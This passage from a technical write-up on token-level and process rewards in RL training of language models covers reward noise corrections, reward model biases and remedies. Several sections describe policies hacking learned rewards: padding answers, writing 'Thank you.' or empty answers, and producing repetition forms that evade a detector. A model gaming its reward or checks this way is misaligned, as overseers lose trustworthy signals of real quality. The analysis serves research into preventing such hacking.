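With a at 0.2 and b at 0.3, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. Correct answers still earn more on average, as they do whenever a + b is below 1, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5 while the KL penalty stays the same. The policy therefore gains less reward by moving away from its starting point, and the paper proves that GRPO settles at a lower accuracy.

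The correction comes from research on mislabelled training data:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.4. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for correct answers and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for wrong ones, which matches the true rewards.

Ordinary GRPO undoes this correction because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by estimating the spread the true rewards would have had, or by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

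They tested Dr. GRPO with existing reward models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (APPS). The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved.

| Task and reward model | a | b | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 73.2 |
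| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Programming, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.231 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The gains reach 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. But the team used one pair of flip rates for all prompts, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant a, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1 / (1 − a − b), which is 2 in the example. Halving the KL penalty and doubling the learning rate would have the same effect. The correction restores the balance between reward and penalty, but it doesn't identify which rewards were flipped, and it doubles the noise along with the signal.

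Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In a test with artificial noise, the corrected Llama policy reached 71.0%, while the same policy reached 65.7% without noise. Under the paper's theory, a corrected run should at best match the noiseless one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the scores of this small model may just vary by several points between runs.

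A deeper problem is that the policy can learn which answers the reward model scores wrongly. A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time instead of flipping at random, so errors that look random across a dataset are tied to particular answers. El Mansouri and colleagues leave to future work noise that changes during training or that the policy exploits.

### Hundreds of scores from one critic

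A token critic can make hundreds of errors in a single response, and since one network makes them all, they are unlikely to be independent. If each token's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two tokens have correlation c, the variance of the total error over T tokens is

T × s² × (1 + (T − 1) × c)

The table applies this to a 500-token response with s = 0.1. The last column gives the number of independent scores whose average would be equally accurate.

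| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the sum | Typical error of the average | Equivalent independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.004 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.011 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.032 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 1 |

At a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 scores are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the error of their sum is 16 times the penalty "Lyon" should get. The noise test on RED doesn't cover this case because Li and colleagues used independent noise and kept the total unchanged, which removed the part of the error that builds up.

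Correlated errors can also be harmless. If a critic underrates every token on some topic by the same amount, equally long answers to a prompt on that topic all lose the same total reward, and subtracting the group's average removes the error. The error doesn't fully cancel if the answers differ in length, because longer answers lose more.

The correction for flipped rewards could be applied to each token, but it would leave some rewards biased if error rates differ between kinds of token. Suppose a critic gives −1 to tokens it marks as wrong, misses 10% of wrong tokens and falsely marks 1% of sound ones. The corrected reward is −1.11 for a marked token and +0.0112 for an unmarked one, so sound tokens average zero. But if all the false marks fall on names and numbers, sound tokens in the plain prose between them always get +0.0112, and another 500 of them would add 5.6 to the total reward.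 Using separate flip rates for different kinds of token would reduce this bias. El Mansouri and colleagues propose a similar refinement for prompts.

### Biases that persist in strong reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for bias by using ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, and most were near the top of the RewardBench ranking at the time.

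The smallest model scored "Love" at 4.28 and "LOVE" at 4.56, a difference of 0.28 from capitalization alone. Near the bottom of its ranking, "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. Rankings differed sharply between models, even those from the same developer. The models overvalued frequent tokens and gave low scores to words for several identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. The scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but this reversed when the question was worded negatively.

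These scores are for complete answers, but they differ only by a constant from the rewards RED would give to the first token of a longer answer, apart from the effect of any end-of-answer marker. A policy trained directly on such rewards would be rewarded for starting its answers with a common word in capitals. Christian and colleagues found similar biases when they searched for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens.

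In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, and tried to remove the biases they found.

| Bias | Finding | Reducible by their method? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured long correct answers, and several newer ones penalized them | Yes |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty | Yes |
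| Position | Results shifted by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option | In three models |
| Agreement with the user | The models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases | No |
| Writing style | Rewards correlated at up to 0.2 to 0.4, positively or negatively, with the style of particular language models | No |

The agreement figures include only questions on which the reward model preferred the right answer when the user made no suggestion. The length result suggests that trying to remove a bias can create the opposite one. Developers trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and some of those models now prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

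To remove a bias, the team takes the model's internal state at the last token for two sets of answers, such as long and short correct solutions. The difference between the average states gives a direction p of length 1, and the repair deletes that direction from each new state h:

repaired state = h − (p · h) × p

In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that test stayed within one percentage point of the original 70.1%. When the repaired models picked the best of 64 solutions to school math problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

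A single direction can also carry useful information. In one reward model, deleting the directions linked to stated confidence cut the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, though in another it doubled the correlation. The method couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The team didn't train policies with the repaired models, so the effect on training is unknown.

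### How a token reward inherits a bias

Suppose the policy writes "I'm not entirely sure, but the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the reward model gives the answer a lower score for hedging. A whole-response reward puts the penalty on every token, including "Paris". RED puts most of it on "not entirely sure", if the score for the partial response drops there. The token rewards correctly locate the cause of the low score, but hedging should not have lowered the score. Better localisation therefore helps the policy learn the reward model's bias faster, just as it helps it learn to avoid errors.

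The other sources of token rewards have similar problems. If people prefer responses with less hedging, DPO makes hedges less likely, so their log-ratios become negative. A critic trained on an AI model's marks may learn that model's stylistic biases. A detector that checks claims against a document is unlikely to penalize hedging itself, but it may make more mistakes on some subjects than on others.

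With RED, a bias that affects only the scores of partial responses cancels on average if the algorithm uses returns, but a bias in the score of the finished response remains.

The repair by Fein and colleagues could in principle be extended to token-level rewards. If the reward model's scoring layer is linear, deleting a direction amounts to subtracting a separate "length score" or "hedging score" from the reward, and RED could subtract the change in that score at each token. But the team found the directions using finished answers, and a direction that represents length in a finished answer may represent something else halfway through a sentence.

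### How a rare error becomes common

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true reward and the learned one the proxy gap. Early in training, a high learned reward usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are less reliable.

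The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns an undeserved bonus of 1, and all answers are otherwise equal. Before training, the average error is 0.0001, which hardly any test would detect. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.05, the factor for the overrated answers is e^20, or about 485 million, so nearly every answer would contain the phrase. With a bonus of 0.1, the factor would be only 7.4, and the phrase would remain rare. Real training usually stops well short of the best policy, and the policy can learn from the bonus only after it writes the phrase by chance. Still, a low average error on the starting policy's answers is weak evidence that the average error will stay low during training.

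For whole-response rewards, the typical course of over-optimisation has been known since 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained policies on small reward models while a larger one stood in for human judgement. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the larger model's score roughly followed

d × (u − v × log d)

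where u and v are constants fitted to each reward model. The score rises, peaks and then falls. A useful comparison would fit the same curve to policies trained on token rewards and on a single score from the same critic, and check which peaks higher. The comparisons in Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concern steps instead. This survey concludes that outcome rewards can beat process rewards in online reinforcement learning, where noisier step rewards may lead to severe reward hacking. It suggests too few step labels as a possible cause.

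### Payment by the token

When token rewards are summed, an answer can score higher just because it is longer. If the average token reward is +0.01, 500 extra tokens add 5 to the total, which would offset five incorrect city names at −1 each.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the padding can be text that the reference model also finds likely. Most of the penalty comes from continuing where the reference model would stop. Suppose the reference model would continue with a probability of 0.001 and the policy nearly always does. With β at 0.05, the penalty for continuing is 0.05 × log(1,000), or about 0.35, while the padding adds 5 to the reward. A value function doesn't help either, because the algorithm treats the extra reward as real.

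A small positive average token score can arise by accident. Q-RM and the critic models from Xu and colleagues learn from the average token score of each response, so adding 0.01 to every token's score doesn't change their predictions of people's preferences. But if PPO then adds up the scores, the extra 0.01 per token rewards the policy for writing more, while −0.01 would reward it for stopping early. RED avoids this problem because its partial scores cancel in the sum, so extra text is rewarded only if it raises the score of the finished answer.

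### Adding up rewards for reasoning steps

The clearest evidence that policies exploit learned rewards comes from process reward models, which score steps of reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that training with these rewards led policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to write nonsense or add needless steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute training collapse to the summing of rewards. They trained a process reward model on human labels for reasoning steps, and it had the best average F1 then reported on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the reward model's step rewards, training collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5%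 before training to around 30%.

Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step. It multiplies each step reward r by a weight that is larger for lower rewards,

weight = e^(−r/τ) / (sum of e^(−r/τ) over all steps)

where τ sets how strongly the lowest reward dominates. As τ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. Everything up to and including that step gets its reward as the return, and later steps get zero.

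The table shows one of their training examples, with τ = 1. The first three steps are a plan for the solution, and the first mistake is in step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return, summed | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
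| Return, PURE | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Summing rewards strongly reinforces the planning steps of a wrong solution and discourages the steps that try to solve the problem. The policies in these runs learned to plan without solving anything. PURE makes every step of the wrong solution less likely, especially the first wrong one.

PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the learned reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every run that relied only on the process reward model eventually had this problem. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless first step can't reflect that the answer will end there.

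### From steps to tokens

The problem with summing is worse for tokens than for steps, because a response has far more tokens. A token critic that reads from left to right would also miss the empty answer, unless it scores the marker that ends the response. With a different baseline, Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step, but this hack doesn't carry over to token rewards because a policy can't merge its tokens.

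Taking the minimum would work less well with tokens than with steps, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low because of noise. If all tokens are sound and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score averages −0.22 for 50 tokens and −0.30 for 500. The method would then penalize a random sound token and all the tokens before it, and would slightly favour short answers. If an answer contained two false claims, the method would penalize only the worse one until the policy had fixed it. PURE places its rewards at the last token of each step, so its experiments don't test a minimum over token scores.

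DeepSeek decided against learned rewards for reasoning and instead used rules that check final answers and run programs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models, whether they score whole answers or steps, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists two further reasons from DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts: general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into small steps, and it is difficult to tell whether an intermediate step is right.

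Token-level rewards don't require anyone to define the units being scored, since software divides text into tokens automatically. But judging each unit is harder, because a single token often can't be right or wrong by itself. Reward hacking and the need to retrain the reward model are problems for any learned reward, including a single score for the whole response. When DeepSeek trained its model on general requests, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking. This is a reason to prefer checkable answers where they exist, but it is not evidence that one learned score is safer than many.

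### Limiting and rescaling the rewards

Token rewards can add up to a large total even when each one is kept within a range. The rewards in *T-REG* stay within ±0.5, but 500 of them could still add up to 250 if PPO summed them. It is more useful to limit the total, as BALTO's balancing does. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* combines a cap on step rewards with a second rule, Delta, that bounds the total, and reports that this reduced reward hacking.

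Subtracting the average token reward of 0.01 removes the reward for extra length only on average. Filler that scores 0.02 per token still adds 0.01 to the total for every extra token. Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation, which amplifies noise once a policy makes few errors. If the scores in a batch of sound answers differ only by noise of about 0.02, the division turns this noise into rewards of about 1.

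Tight limits can also slow learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes evidence that a policy can learn more slowly and end up worse with an accurate reward model whose scores vary little than with a less accurate one whose scores vary more. A limit that prevents hacking may also remove some of this useful variation.

### Adding a reward for the whole response

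Another remedy is to add the token rewards to a separate reward for the finished response:

total = whole-response reward + λ × sum of token rewards

λ needs to be chosen carefully, because with λ at 0.1, the 500 extra tokens from the length example still add 0.5 to the reward, half of the 1 given for a correct answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested a combination of this kind with step rewards and PURE. They provided correct answers for 800 of about 8,000 problems and used only the process reward model for the rest. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of each run's best checkpoint on the five tests.

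| Starting model | Before training | Step rewards only | Answer checks only | Step rewards with some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best with all three models, and training stayed about as stable as with answer checks alone. The largest lead, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with either reward alone. On the other four tests, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The leads with the other two models don't depend on AMC23 in this way, but they are only two to three points.

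Answer checks can fail too. In a run with doubled step rewards, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, the process reward model didn't penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. When the team gave repetitive solutions no credit, the policy began producing forms of repetition that their detector missed.

The second reward must also be right where the first is wrong. In mathematics, the correctness of the final answer provides an independent check on the step rewards. For tone, developers would probably use a learned reward model that scores the whole response, perhaps trained on the same preferences as the token critic. If both penalize hedging, combining them doesn't correct that bias.

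### Updating the reward model during training

PRIME, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, updates its token rewards as the policy changes. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model trained only to predict whether answers are correct can also reward parts of an answer, if its score is a log-ratio as in DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later methods, describes how PRIME applies this. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model computes a log-ratio for every token, and PRIME retrains the reward model on whether the final answers are correct. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), PRIME uses these token rewards directly when it estimates advantages.

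Suppose the reward model overrates "Certainly" as an opening word. The policy starts to use it more, but the share of correct answers doesn't rise. The next updates then train the reward model on many wrong answers that begin with "Certainly", so the word's reward should fall. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding it. Updating the reward model should work best for errors that the policy exploits often, since those produce the most new examples.

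Direct evidence that the updates prevent hacking is harder to find. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* credits online updates of a process reward model with reducing it, but this is a survey's judgement, not a measurement. Cheng and colleagues compared a published PRIME model, which averaged 48.9% on the five tests, with their own policy, which was trained from the same starting model using only answer checks and averaged 48.3%. Their training data and settings differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the token rewards, but it doesn't suggest a large benefit.

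PRIME also needs a reliable label for every new answer. These labels are easy to get in mathematics and programming, but for a condescending tone, people or an AI judge would have to label new answers throughout training. If the judge scores condescending answers highly, the updates will train the reward model to do the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.
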